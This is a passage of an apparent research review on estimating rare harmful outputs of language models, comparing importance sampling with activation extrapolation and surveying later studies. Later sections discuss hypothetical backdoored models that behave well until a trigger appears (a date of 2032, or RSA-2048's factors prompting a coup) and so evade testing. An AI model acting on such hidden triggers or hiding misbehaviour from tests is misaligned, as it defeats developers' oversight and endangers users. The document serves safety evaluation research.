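The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. The 2024 scores measure how much information a method's estimates contain after correction using known probabilities, while the 2026 scores measure how far off the raw estimates are. For example, ITGIS's raw estimates on the 4-layer model scored about as badly as estimating zero for every target, but with the fitted curve ITGIS had a lower loss than QLD, 1.92 against 2.16.

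The raw scores are more relevant to a tester who has a new model and no known probabilities, provided the tester would actually use a zero as an estimate. The 2024 scores are more relevant for judging which method can distinguish rarer outputs from more common ones.

QLD's lead at $\alpha=2$ is weak evidence that it can tell which targets are rarer, because the loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. Giving every target the same estimate of $10^{-5}$, the top of the range, would not distinguish between them, but it would never be a serious underestimate. Its average loss would be about 4, which is lower than QLD's on any of the three models.

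No one has published a score for GA-AMLS with the fitted curve. GA-AMLS's average error varied between targets by 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and input distribution, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD. The curve can remove a consistent bias but not scatter, so calibration might help QLD more and could put it ahead of GA-AMLS.

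## What each method knows about the network

The labels "white-box" and "black-box" don't show what information about the network each method in the 2024 comparison used. In his 2025 talk, Hilton described the comparison as one between white-box methods, which look inside the model, and black-box methods, which don't. He counted importance sampling as black-box. On that description, the result suggests that looking inside a network gains little.

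### Access, assumptions and accounts

Structural knowledge is information about how a network computes its output, rather than what it outputs. Information is structural if someone could use it to distinguish two networks that give the same logits on every prompt but compute them differently. For example, one network might compare two tokens directly, while the other has memorised a list of matching pairs. A tester who only runs prompts and reads the logits will learn the same things about both.

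"Using a network's structure" can mean three things. The first is access, meaning which internal quantities a method reads, such as activations, weights or gradients. The second is an assumption about the form of those quantities, for example that two parts of an activation are independent. The third is knowledge, which requires such an assumption to be at least roughly true.

The most demanding kind of knowledge is an explicit explanation of why the output occurs, precise enough to derive a probability from it. Hilton describes such an explanation as a formal object that an algorithm takes as input, and it need not make sense to a human. In his example, three neurons each check a different detail of the input, and the model misbehaves only if all three fire. An algorithm that found this arrangement could estimate the risk without having an input that makes all three fire.

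The earlier example in which three pairs of positions must match, with 100 equally likely tokens at each position, shows how much these can differ. A tester with full access could record every activation on 65,536 random prompts and have only a 6% chance of seeing the target. A tester who assumed that each token has its own separate effect would look for favourable tokens, but there are none. Once someone has discovered the rule that all three pairs must match, a tester can calculate the probability as $(1/100)^3=10^{-6}$ without running the model.

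### What the methods use

Every method runs the whole network. The table shows what each one reads from those runs, and what else it needs.

| Method | Output tokens | Logits | Gradients through all layers | Last-layer statistics | Unembedding matrix | Exact input probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| ITGIS | Yes | Only through gradients | Yes, averaged over prompts | No | No | Yes |
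| MHIS | Yes | The target's | Yes, for each prompt | No | No | Yes, as ratios |
| GLD | No | The target's and the highest | No | No | No | No |
| QLD | No | All, through the matrix | No | Mean, covariance and samples | Yes | No |
| GA-AMLS | No | All, through the matrix | No | Mean, covariance and samples | Yes | No |

The gradient in GA-AMLS comes from its assumed distribution of activations, so it doesn't require a backward pass through the network.

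Exact input probabilities describe the prompts, not the network. MHIS needs slightly less of this information than ITGIS because it only compares the probabilities of two tokens at the same position.

No row of the table contains an account of why the target appears.

### The argument from the 2024 result

The 2024 result invites the following argument:

1. Importance sampling estimated rare outputs better than activation extrapolation did.
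2. Importance sampling uses less structural knowledge.
3. That difference, and not some flaw in the rival method, explains the outcome.
4. The cases in the benchmark resemble the cases that matter.

If all of this is true, good estimates need little structural knowledge. But the reversal under raw scores makes it doubtful that importance sampling estimates better in general, and three small models are a narrow basis for conclusions about the cases that matter. Even if importance sampling does estimate better and the results extend to those cases, the argument also depends on the claims about what the methods used and why one did better.

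### Whether importance sampling uses less structural knowledge

Importance sampling uses more access to the network than QLD does. Its gradients come from a backward pass through every layer, so they depend on weights throughout the network, while QLD uses only the 512 activation values at the end.

An audience member at Hilton's talk asked in what sense QLD was white-box, since it seemed to look only at the model's outputs. Hilton replied that QLD works on the final hidden layer, which is one linear step away from the logits, and that the split between the labels was "a little bit arbitrary". He added that the black-box methods also use gradients, but so does ordinary training, which people usually call black-box.

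Because the logits are a linear function of the 512 activations, a tester who could read all 48,262 logits could reconstruct the activations up to a change of coordinates. Whitening removes the effect of that change, apart from a rotation that makes no difference to QLD. QLD would therefore return the same estimate for any two networks with the same logits. By the definition above, QLD uses no structural information, only the logits and an assumption of independence.

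Gradients could differ between the two networks because they depend on how a network handles input values between 0 and 1, which no real prompt contains, so they are technically structural. But the samplers use them only to estimate how one output, the target's logit, would change if one token replaced another. A tester could measure this exactly without gradients by running the model on every altered prompt, but for a 33-token prompt that would take up to 1.6 million runs instead of one backward pass.

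MHIS depends on gradients even less, since it uses them only to suggest replacement tokens. If it drew suggestions from the input distribution instead, the acceptance test would still make the walk converge to the same proposal distribution, though probably much more slowly.

The gradients save a great deal of computation, but they don't show what the layers do. For example, a gradient can show that putting "cat" in the fifth position would raise the target's logit, but not whether the network is matching "cat" with an earlier word, completing a phrase or doing something else.

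Importance sampling assumes less than activation extrapolation, at least when comparing MHIS with QLD. QLD has to assume independence, while MHIS only needs the target's logit to be a useful guide to hits and single-token changes to be enough to reach them. However, QLD's assumption appears to be wrong, so it is odd to count it as extra knowledge.

The claim that importance sampling used less structural knowledge is therefore false if it refers to access to the network, and true only in a weak sense if it refers to assumptions about the network. Neither kind of method had an explicit account of the network's structure, so the 2024 experiment can't measure how useful such an account would be. This matters most for ARC's hope of finding and using the structure in a network.

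### Whether that difference explains the outcome

Wu and Hilton attribute QLD's plateau to "a poor independence assumption", so another method with a better assumption might not plateau.

The two families also use assumptions differently. Importance sampling uses its assumption to choose which prompts to try, then runs the real network on each prompt and corrects for how it was chosen. A bad assumption wastes runs and may leave some hits undiscovered, but it doesn't change the quantity the method estimates. QLD uses its assumption to calculate the probability itself, so if the two parts of the activation are not independent, it gives a precise estimate of the wrong probability.

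Parulekar and Liu tested GA-AMLS with different assumptions about the tail, keeping its access to the network the same. Depending only on the assumption, the method severely underestimated almost none of the `hex` targets or nearly all of them.

There is similar evidence within importance sampling. ITGIS and MHIS both use gradients through every layer and exact input probabilities, but ITGIS treats the effects of tokens as additive. On the 4-layer model, the gap in loss between the two was 0.44, larger than the gap of 0.24 between ITGIS and QLD. If Wu and Hilton are right that interactions between tokens made ITGIS do relatively worse in deeper models, its problem was a wrong assumption about structure. Structure would still matter in that case, because MHIS did better by using a proposal that could follow the interactions ITGIS ignored.

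The two families also differed in ways that have little to do with knowledge of the network:

- Importance sampling chooses its own prompts, so it can find real examples of the target and collect more like them. QLD works with random prompts, which usually include no examples.
- It knows the exact probability of every prompt.
- Wu and Hilton tuned its temperature on tokens with known probabilities, whereas QLD has no temperature to tune.

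The first of these could be the most important. A method that can run the network on any prompt and observe the rare output directly has a large advantage over one that has to infer the tail from ordinary cases. That would be a reason to search for inputs, though knowledge of the network's structure could still help the search.

The published comparison is also limited because it does not include the strongest alternatives, methods that model the intermediate layers. The Alignment Research Center mentions layer-by-layer activation modelling as a direction for future work, and Hilton says the methods the team hopes for would make much more use of those layers than QLD does. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method of this kind for a much simpler case, untrained feed-forward networks. The method works from the networks' weights,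 and its advantage over ordinary sampling grows as the probability being estimated falls.

Still, a sceptic could reasonably blame structural methods in general, not just QLD, and expect them to rely on bad assumptions. Any method that estimates a tail without observing it must assume something about it, and there may be no way to check that assumption. ARC's earlier Gaussian models had this problem, including the one that used the intermediate layers, and QLD was the best of several attempts.

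But all of these methods, including QLD, failed because they relied on means and covariances, which are too crude for trained transformers. Their failures are weaker evidence against methods that would use a more detailed description.

### Three readings of the result

Wu and Hilton call QLD an "early proof of concept" for replacing importance sampling with deductive estimates that presume independence. This description is fair if it means that such an estimate can do better than a constant guess, as QLD did on average on all three models. QLD's results don't establish that the approach improves on searching for inputs.

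A year later, Hilton summarized the experiments by saying that black-box methods were "currently" in the lead. He added that ARC still had theoretical reasons to expect white-box methods to win eventually, and had gone back to simpler networks to look for them. On this reading, the result applies to the algorithms available at the time. He also said the team had worked hard to make the black-box methods good. The team deserves credit for that, though it left out stronger samplers, which might have widened the gap.

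David Matolcsi, whom the Alignment Research Center (ARC) credits with theoretical contributions to the project, is blunter. He considers the paper a negative result for ARC's methods. He finds it interesting and is glad that ARC ran the experiments, but he thinks readers shouldn't overlook the negative result because the paper is interesting.

Matolcsi seems right about the methods ARC had in 2024. ARC developed them, designed the benchmark and chose the scoring rule, and fairly simple samplers still beat them. The later reversal under raw scores weakens this point, but nobody had that result at the time. Hilton's "currently" is also justified, because the experiment didn't include the kind of method his expectation is about. The disagreement is mostly over how likely ARC is to build such a method, and a comparison between QLD and two samplers can't settle that.

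### How to isolate structural knowledge

A better experiment would add one kind of information at a time and keep everything else fixed, including the total cost.

Liu and colleagues come closest to this. In one of their tests, a small language model continues a story about a girl who finds a large cabinet, and the rare event is a toxic continuation, with a probability of about $1.2\times10^{-5}$. Each version of their method was allowed 14,336 samples, and the versions differed only in the information they used to group unfinished stories before copying some and dropping others. One version grouped them at random, and another by how toxic the text was so far. Other versions grouped them first by the model's internal representations and later by the toxicity score.

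Over 40 runs, the average estimate was off by 73% with random groups, by 50% with the toxicity score alone, and by only 1% to 4% in the three versions that used internal representations. These figures exaggerate the contrast because the method is unbiased however it forms the groups, so the error of the average is partly due to chance. The 50% error with the toxicity score alone is within the range expected by chance.

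The spread between individual runs is a better guide. For the same precision, the best version with internal representations needed about half as many samples as naive sampling, while using only the toxicity score took more than two and a half times as many as naive sampling. One of the three versions with internal representations did no better than naive sampling, so the choice of representations also matters. The spread is a rough figure, because a few lucky runs can change it considerably when the event is this rare.

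Even so, this is evidence that access to a network's internals can help without an explanation of why the output occurs. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the representations, and nobody had to interpret them.

A natural first step would be to run MHIS on the 2024 benchmark without gradients, drawing its suggested tokens from the input distribution. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so this version could take about three times as many steps with the same compute. Comparing its accuracy with that of standard MHIS would show how much gradients improve the estimates for a given amount of compute. The next version could also use intermediate activations, for example by suggesting changes that produce activation patterns found in prompts where the target is nearly the top output.

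The last version would add an explicit account of the target, and would need a control, such as an account of the same form that describes a different target. If the wrong account helped as much as the right one, the improvement would have come from the added complexity rather than the information in the account.

Nobody has a complete account of how a trained transformer produces a given token, so this part of the experiment would have to start with a small network that has a built-in mechanism, such as the three matching pairs. A tester could build some of the pairs into an importance sampler, which would then always draw matching tokens at those positions. All hits would have the same weight, so the precision of the estimate would depend only on how common hits are among the samples.

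| Pairs revealed | Share of draws that are hits | Draws needed for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 100 million |
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 million |
| 2 | 1% | 9,900 |
| 3 | 100% | 1 |

Figures like these would show how much compute is worth using to learn about the network's structure. In this case, discovering the first pair would be worthwhile if it took less compute than 99 million runs of the model. With two pairs already known, discovering the third would be worthwhile only if it took less than about 9,900 runs.

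## Whether the result carries over to larger models and hidden triggers

The argument from the 2024 result also assumes that the benchmark resembles the cases that matter. These include harmful replies from widely used models and models that behave well until a hidden trigger appears, neither of which is in the benchmark. Researchers have since estimated rare outputs on much larger models, but none repeated the 2024 comparison, and work on hidden triggers is still mostly theoretical.

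### What the benchmark leaves out

Wu and Hilton name two main limitations. The first is that every prompt consists of independent tokens. This favours importance sampling, because ITGIS requires independent tokens by definition and MHIS is much easier to run with them. When MHIS replaces a token, it draws from a fixed list of probabilities for that position. If another language model generated the prompts, the right probabilities would depend on the tokens before and after that position, and a model that generates text from left to right doesn't supply them directly. MHIS could use rougher probabilities and let the acceptance test correct for them, but each step would then need extra runs of the model that generated the prompts. QLD would need no change, since it only uses samples.

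The second limitation is that the target is a single token. Wu and Hilton concede that this is unrealistic, because a developer worried about one token could filter it out. Worrying behaviours are more likely to involve long replies or a series of actions. This limitation favours QLD, which relies on the target's region being convex. One could probably extend QLD to an exact sequence of tokens, because the activations that produce the sequence, taken together across its positions, still form a convex region. But a harmful reply can take many forms, and their combined region is not convex. Importance sampling doesn't need a convex region, because it only has to run the model and check the reply.

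Parulekar and Liu add that the benchmark has no natural prompts, no instructions to follow and no failures that unfold over several steps. They also say nobody has tested whether their findings about GA-AMLS hold for models of modern size.

The choice of targets matters too. Every target had already appeared a few times on the random prompts used to compute the reference values, so the benchmark could not have included an output whose trigger no feasible search would reach.

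### Reweighting replies from an altered model

The study by Angell and colleagues is the closest of the larger-model studies to the benchmark's importance sampling. For a fixed prompt, they sample replies from an altered, more harmful version of the model and reweight them. They blend this version with the original to avoid extreme weights, choose the settings on a tenth of the requests, and use the same altered model for every request.

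They tested this on five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using their 313 harmful requests. For most requests, 1,000 replies from the altered model gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original. They put the overall saving at 10 to 20 times, and report that 500 replies are enough to estimate a probability of around $10^{-4}$. At that probability, a tester who sampled 500 replies from the original model would see no harmful ones 95% of the time.

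Angell and colleagues found that the method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (presenting invented facts as true), testing each on 20 harmless but leading questions. The gain over naive sampling was larger for sycophancy, which was the rarer of the two.

This result is a success for importance sampling, but the method uses more of the network than MHIS or QLD does. It alters activations inside the model, where a simple change makes a whole class of replies more common. The method therefore relies on crude knowledge of the model's structure, and the reweighting corrects for that crudeness, provided that the altered model still produces the main kinds of harmful reply.

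The checks cover only fairly common failures. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018, and anything much rarer than $10^{-4}$ usually doesn't appear in a sample that size. Angell and colleagues left out requests with no harmful reply in the 10,000 when they compared the two sets of estimates, yet some of their estimates are far below $10^{-4}$. For one request to Phi-4, another of the five models, the estimate was $5\times10^{-12}$, while a reworded version had an estimate of $1.5\times10^{-3}$. The first figure may be right, but the estimate would also be very low if the altered model missed the main way Phi-4 produces harmful replies, and 10,000 ordinary replies wouldn't be enough to detect the mistake.

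Liu and colleagues compared this method with their own and with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, the stronger sampler ARC had named. On the story about the cabinet, where the probability of a toxic continuation is about $1.2\times10^{-5}$, the average of 40 runs was 35% too high for the altered model and 11% too high for twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Both varied more between runs than naive sampling would have. Judging by this spread, they would need about 1.6 and 2.1 times as many samples as naive sampling, respectively, for the same precision.

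The importance sampling estimates were zero in only 11% and 12.5% of runs, whereas naive sampling would have returned zero in about 84%. A few runs with heavily weighted hits probably account for much of the spread in the estimates. Most single runs were still more informative than naive sampling.

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of harmful request, with 1,024 replies per run. The average of five runs was off by 14% to 26% for their own method, 31% to 129% for the altered model and 54% to 100% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo. But the outputs were not very rare, with true rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. Naive sampling with the same number of replies would typically have been off by 6% to 22%. The test therefore doesn't show that any of the three methods improves on naive sampling for a model of this size.

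Their results show how a missed route can affect a real estimate. On another story, they set a strict toxicity threshold, then reused the same samples with a looser threshold that raised the true probability from $4.4\times10^{-5}$ to $2.9\times10^{-4}$. The two methods with custom proposals were within 8% of the true probability before the change and about 60% too low after it. The versions of their method that used internal representations were within 2% under the looser threshold.

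### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues allow both the query and the reply to vary. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a random reply to it shows the target behaviour. A small test set contains few queries with a high elicitation probability, but a large deployment will contain more. They aim to predict the highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries.

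Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large $n$ this often follows

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k},$$

with constants $C$ and $k$ that depend on the model and the kind of query. Jones and colleagues estimate them from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

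Suppose one query in 100 reaches $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds, and the formula predicts the same factor for every further tenfold increase in queries. One query in 10,000 should reach about 0.002, and one in 100,000 about 0.017. A test with 1,000 queries would have shown nothing above $10^{-4}$ or so.

The tests used versions of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5, with queries about 19 dangerous substances. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the results were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single riskiest query, 72% of forecasts across all test and deployment sizes were that close. The average error for that query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

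This method also extrapolates, so its accuracy depends on the assumed shape of the tail, as with GLD and GA-AMLS. Jones and colleagues compared their extreme-value fit with a method that fits a bell curve to all the queries on a transformed scale. The bell curve underestimated the risk of the riskiest query 72% of the time, against 34% for the extreme-value fit. Predictions of how many queries would exceed a set threshold were off by 3.3 to 4 orders of magnitude with the bell curve and by about 0.8 with the extreme-value fit.

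The method uses no activations or gradients. In most of the experiments, the elicitation probability was the probability of one specific harmful text, which can be computed in a single run of the model. Angell and colleagues object that a handwritten text poorly represents all harmful replies, so they used their own estimates. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests for testing and the other 70% to represent deployment. They predicted from the test set the chance that at least one unseen request would exceed a given level of risk, and the predictions were close. If 1% of tested requests exceed the level, the predicted chance for 100 unseen requests is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

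Both forecasts assume that unseen queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones and that the risk rises gradually towards the tail. If one query in a billion always causes a failure and the rest never do, the ten highest probabilities in any test set of practical size will not reveal that risk.

### Random walks through whole replies

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies a method that physicists use to study rare changes in molecules. The prompt is again fixed and the reply random. The paper estimates how often TinyStories-8M, an eight-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories, would produce 100-token continuations that are very hard to read.

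The method starts with one continuation, cuts it at a random point, and has the model rewrite everything after the cut. It then accepts or rejects the new version, favoring text that is harder to read. The long-run distribution has the same form as the proposal in MHIS, with the readability score in place of the target's logit. Because the model writes each new version, its token probabilities cancel out of the acceptance test. The tester needs only the text, so the method could work through a commercial interface.

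MHIS uses one temperature, but Dorman and colleagues use ten strengths of preference in each direction and combine all the samples with some ordinary ones, so that the whole estimate doesn't depend on one setting. Each set of estimates took about 400 million tokens. With the same number of tokens, direct sampling produced 4.2 million continuations, with hardly any in the far tail, while the random walk reached outcomes orders of magnitude rarer.

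The estimates are rough. In some parts of the tail, doubling the length of the walks changed an estimate by about its own size, and Dorman and colleagues claim only that the order of magnitude is likely to be right. The walks also produced examples to study. Many of the hardest texts repeated one syllable dozens of times, which suggests that a filter that needs little compute could catch them.

The method depends on a score that changes gradually. Dorman and colleagues note that if the property of interest is almost always zero, a tester has to construct a smoother score that tends to rise as the property gets closer to occurring.

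### Extrapolating between two models

A tester can also extrapolate from a less safe variant of a model to the original. The two models' logits are mixed at every token, in proportions that range from all variant to all original. Harmful replies are common when the variant makes up most of the mix and become rarer as the original's share grows. On Qwen 3 4B, an open model with four billion parameters, the logarithm of the harmful rate fell roughly linearly once the rate was below 50%.

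If the rate is 10% in an even mixture and 1% when the original model's share is 60%, the extrapolated rate falls tenfold for each further 10 percentage points and reaches $10^{-6}$ at the original model. A few hundred replies per mixture are enough to measure the first two rates, but the drop from 1% to $10^{-6}$ rests on the assumption that the logarithm of the rate keeps falling in a straight line.

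The method had to pick out requests with at least one harmful reply in 100,000 from among those that had produced none in 100 attempts. It matched naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies, and it did better than importance sampling. This reverses the 2024 ranking, but the importance sampler here sampled directly from the less safe variant, without the blending that Angell and colleagues use to keep weights moderate. The task also checks only whether riskier requests get higher estimates so, like the fitted curve in the 2024 scores, it does not penalize a method whose estimates are all ten times too high.

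The approach can also miss the original model's rare failures if they are of a kind that the variant seldom shows. Adding more of the variant won't make these failures common, and the line will describe some other failure. Importance sampling can miss them too, but its estimate remains unbiased.

### How rare the tested outputs were

The last column of the table gives roughly the rarest output each study could check against direct sampling or a larger set of queries.

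| Study or method | What is random | What it uses from the network | Rarest output checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Prompt | Gradients or last-layer activations | $10^{-9}$ |
| Angell and colleagues | Reply | Internal activations, token probabilities | $10^{-4}$ |
| Liu and colleagues | Reply | Internal activations | $10^{-6}$ on stories, $10^{-4}$ on Llama-3.1-8B |
| Jones and colleagues | Query and reply | Token probabilities | One query in 90,000 |
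| Dorman and colleagues | Reply | Text only | $2\times10^{-7}$ |
| Mixing two models | Reply | Logits of both models | $10^{-5}$ |

Studies of larger models tend to test less rare outputs, because measuring the true rates of very rare ones takes too much compute. Nobody has compared methods on models with billions of parameters in the range used for the 2024 comparison, $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$. Nor has anyone run QLD or GA-AMLS on a model that large. The studies show that importance sampling can work on realistic replies, often with help from the network's internals, but they don't show how it would compare with activation extrapolation there.

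All of these methods also need some gradual sign of the behaviour, such as an altered model that shows it often, a query that makes it slightly more likely, or a score that rises as the behaviour gets closer. With a hidden trigger, there may be no such sign.

### An output that is easy to estimate but hard to find

Wu and Hilton give a theoretical case in which importance sampling must fail. Their example uses SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. To find an input that gives a chosen output, nobody knows a practical method much faster than trying inputs one by one.

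For a model that computes this hash, the rare output could be any hash that starts with 60 zero bits. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others, the probability of such an output is $2^{-60}$, or about $9\times10^{-19}$. Calculating this takes one line of arithmetic, but finding an input that produces such an output takes about $2^{60}$ tries, or 37 years at a billion tries a second.

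Importance sampling needs to find these inputs, but favouring certain inputs doesn't help because changing any part of the input scrambles the whole output. An input whose output has 30 leading zeros is no closer to one whose output has 60 than any other input is. ITGIS or MHIS would therefore almost certainly return an estimate of zero.

QLD would fail too, because it splits each activation into only two parts, so its smallest nonzero estimate from 65,536 samples is about $2^{-32}$. The calculation that works splits the output into its 60 bits. A tester who didn't know that the bits were balanced could measure how often each one is zero in 65,536 runs and multiply the 60 frequencies, with a relative error of about 3%. The hash example therefore supports a presumption of independence, but not QLD, the method that lost in 2024.

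It also shows why the presumption must be based on some knowledge of the network. Suppose someone has changed the function so that it outputs only zeros whenever the first 30 bits of the input match a secret code. For random inputs, the true probability is then about $2^{-30}$, a billion times higher than the estimate. In 65,536 runs, the chance of seeing an all-zero output even once is 0.006%, so the samples would almost certainly look as random as before. Finding the extra rule would require examining how the function works.

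### The model that waits for 2032

Hilton gives a more realistic example of a hidden trigger. A model infers the year from every input, behaves exactly as its developers want if it concludes that 2032 has not yet arrived, and otherwise does something completely different.

To catch this by searching, a tester has to convince the model that the year is 2032. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles may not be enough, because a capable model could notice other details that don't fit. For instance, the president's name might be implausible, because the tester doesn't know who will be president in 2032.

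Hilton argues that low probability estimation would make the task easier, because the tester only needs a distribution that contains some convincing documents. The tester could choose the president's name at random, along with other details that nobody can know yet. Most of the documents would be unconvincing, but a few might have every detail right.

Suppose the model checks three such details, and a random document has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each check. Among 65,536 documents, about 66 would pass any given check, but the chance that even one passes all three is less than 0.01%. A method that identified the three checks inside the network, and established that the bad behaviour requires all of them, could multiply the probabilities to get an estimate of $10^{-9}$.

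If the probability of the bad behaviour rises a little when only one of the three checks succeeds, MHIS can follow the increase and find the trigger's details one at a time. If the probability does not change until all three succeed, the output cannot guide the search. In that case, the final layer may also contain no trace of the separate checks, which would leave QLD and GA-AMLS with nothing to extrapolate from. Finding the checks would then require a method that looks at earlier layers, and Hilton acknowledges that his team has not demonstrated such a method on realistic transformers.

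False alarms are also a risk, since a model might accidentally do something harmful on the strange inputs in a very wide distribution. Wu and Hilton say the definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough to rule out such accidents.

### Estimates as something to train against

ARC had another reason to stay interested in activation extrapolation after importance sampling outperformed it. A developer could make a rare output rarer by training the model to lower the estimate of that output's probability, and the effect of this training depends on the estimation method.

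An importance sampling estimate is an average over sampled prompts. To train against it, replace the yes-or-no test for a hit with a smooth version $c_\theta(x)$, which is near 1 on hits and near 0 elsewhere, and where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. With the sampled prompts $x_j$ and their importance weights $w(x_j)$ held fixed, the gradient of the estimate is

$$\nabla_\theta\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)\,\nabla_\theta c_\theta(x_j).$$

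Only the sampled prompts contribute, and those far from a hit contribute almost nothing. Training therefore changes how the model behaves on the bad prompts the search has found, which is essentially adversarial training, a standard way of making models more robust. If the search finds no hits, the estimate is zero and the model has little to learn from.

Wu and Hilton point out that any method of searching for bad prompts can become an importance sampler, as MHIS shows, as long as the tester can compute the weights. Hilton notes, however, that an estimator has to cover all the main kinds of bad prompts, while an attacker needs only some bad prompts.

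An activation extrapolation estimate depends on the distribution of activations for ordinary prompts, so training can lower it without any bad examples. In the earlier example for GLD, an average shortfall of 12 in the target's logit gave an estimate of $2.9\times10^{-7}$. If training increases the shortfall to 14.4 and leaves the spread unchanged, the estimate drops to about $10^{-9}$. QLD counts successes, and a count doesn't change gradually, so it would need a smoother version before training could lower its estimate.

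This would be valuable for a trigger that nobody can find, but only if the real probability falls along with the estimate. In the GLD example, training could widen the gap on every ordinary prompt without affecting a hidden trigger. The model would then be as dangerous as before, even though the estimate would be almost 300 times lower.

Matolcsi similarly argues that training against an unreliable estimate could teach a model to score well on the estimate instead of becoming safer. His main doubts are about ARC's more ambitious version. He still thinks the general idea is promising and that experiments with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind could be useful.

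### Correlations that the model doesn't contain

One of Matolcsi's objections concerns the input distribution. Suppose analysis shows that a network behaves catastrophically when a prompt is at once extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is $(2/10{,}000)^3=8\times10^{-12}$. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is one catastrophe every 50 days on average.

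But the properties may well be correlated. If half of the extremely unkind prompts are also extremely untrue, and half of those are extremely unnecessary, the probability is $5\times10^{-5}$. This is more than six million times higher than if the properties were independent, and it means about 125,000 catastrophes a day. We could not tell which figure is right even with perfect knowledge of the network, because the correlation depends on what people write.

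According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that an estimate only has to reflect what the model itself "knows". If the model's weights encode a link between unkindness and untruth, the method should detect it, and if they don't, the method can't be expected to do better. Matolcsi thinks this is a reasonable standard for catching a model that is planning something. He doubts it would help with everyday forecasts, since a model usually has no information about how often users will provoke it. He also says that after a year at ARC he still could not explain what it means for a model to "know" such a probability.

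The objection seems sound for forecasts of real use. The benchmark avoids the problem because its tokens are independent by design, so there are no correlations between positions to get wrong. The problem is smaller for a method that samples real queries, as Jones and colleagues hope developers will do with past usage, because those queries already contain the correlations. The 2024 contest could not show this advantage of sampling.

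Long replies also make estimation harder. Matolcsi asks how anyone could estimate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words and ends with a particular threat. A story could reach that ending in a great many unlikely ways. If the model can also search the web as it writes, the chance depends on what it finds.

### Triggers outside any constructed distribution

The plan for the 2032 model relies on a tester who can write a suitable distribution of documents. Matolcsi expects this to be very hard. Every document has to be realistic, and the tester has to guess what kind of document might trigger the model without knowing a specific one that would.

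For some triggers, no such guess would be enough. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has found. Matolcsi recalls an example from Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, in which a model behaves well until it sees those two primes and then attempts a coup. The model can recognise the primes easily by multiplying them. Perhaps one day somebody will have enough computing power to find them, and their appearance in an input would then show that the model is no longer in a test.

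A tester could include random primes of the right size in the prompts, but there are about $10^{305}$ of them, so even a perfect estimate of the probability of a coup would be far too small to matter. Training to reduce it would have no noticeable effect on the model because the signal would be lost in the noise. In the hash example the tiny probability was the right answer to the question, but here it is right for the constructed distribution and almost useless for predicting what the model will do when somebody publishes the primes.

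Matolcsi says that ARC acknowledges the problem and believes solving it will take more sophisticated versions of low probability estimation, but that he knows of no proposed solution. Hilton has since suggested a possible approach: describing a distribution by a condition its inputs must meet instead of a procedure for generating them. His example is the set of all inputs whose hash starts with a long string of zeros. Nobody can produce such an input, but an estimator might still be able to predict what the model would do with one.

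A tester could also define a distribution over prompts that contain two primes whose product is RSA-2048. Under that distribution, the trigger is always present, and the probability of a coup is close to 1. But the tester would have to think of the condition in advance, and a model could use any of many similar puzzles. The estimator would also have to work without any samples, which rules out importance sampling, QLD and GA-AMLS.

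## Estimates deduced from the weights without sampling

An estimator that uses no samples has to work from the network's weights and a description of the inputs. It uses these to describe the first layer's activations, uses that description to describe the second layer's, and continues through the last layer, where it estimates the probability of the rare output. ARC calls these estimates mechanistic. Its researchers have made them work well on networks with random weights, but not yet on trained language models.

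### The presumption of independence

A complete description of a layer's activations would usually be too large to compute, so a practical method has to leave most of it out. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu studied a principle for doing this that mathematicians already use informally. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) states it as the presumption that two expressions are independent unless there is an argument to the contrary.

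Wu's thesis shows how much an estimate can depend on those arguments, using the number of valid Sudoku grids as an example. A grid has 27 constraints, because each row, column and box must contain every digit once. Treating all 27 as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 grids. Filling every box correctly first, and then treating the row and column constraints as independent, gives about 15,000. The true number is about $7\times10^{21}$. Accounting for one kind of dependence raised the estimate by a factor of several hundred million, but the estimate is still far too low because the rows and columns also depend on one another.

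Christiano and colleagues ask whether a general algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator, could estimate any mathematical quantity this way. It would start by assuming independence and revise its estimate as people supplied arguments. They leave open whether it could accept all the good arguments without also accepting spurious ones. QLD uses the presumption of independence crudely, since it applies it once, at the last layer, and never revises it.

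### One layer at a time

In 2024, Mark Xu described a layer-by-layer version in the Alignment Research Center's essay on tail risk. The tester chooses a family of distributions to describe activations and a rule for picking the member that best fits each new layer. If the test for catastrophe is itself a neural network, it adds more layers at the end.

The simplest family is the Gaussians, which need only a mean and a covariance matrix for each layer. A single step shows the appeal. Suppose the input $x$ is a standard normal variable and the network has one neuron, a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The mean output is

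$$\int_0^\infty x\,\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dx=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.399.$$

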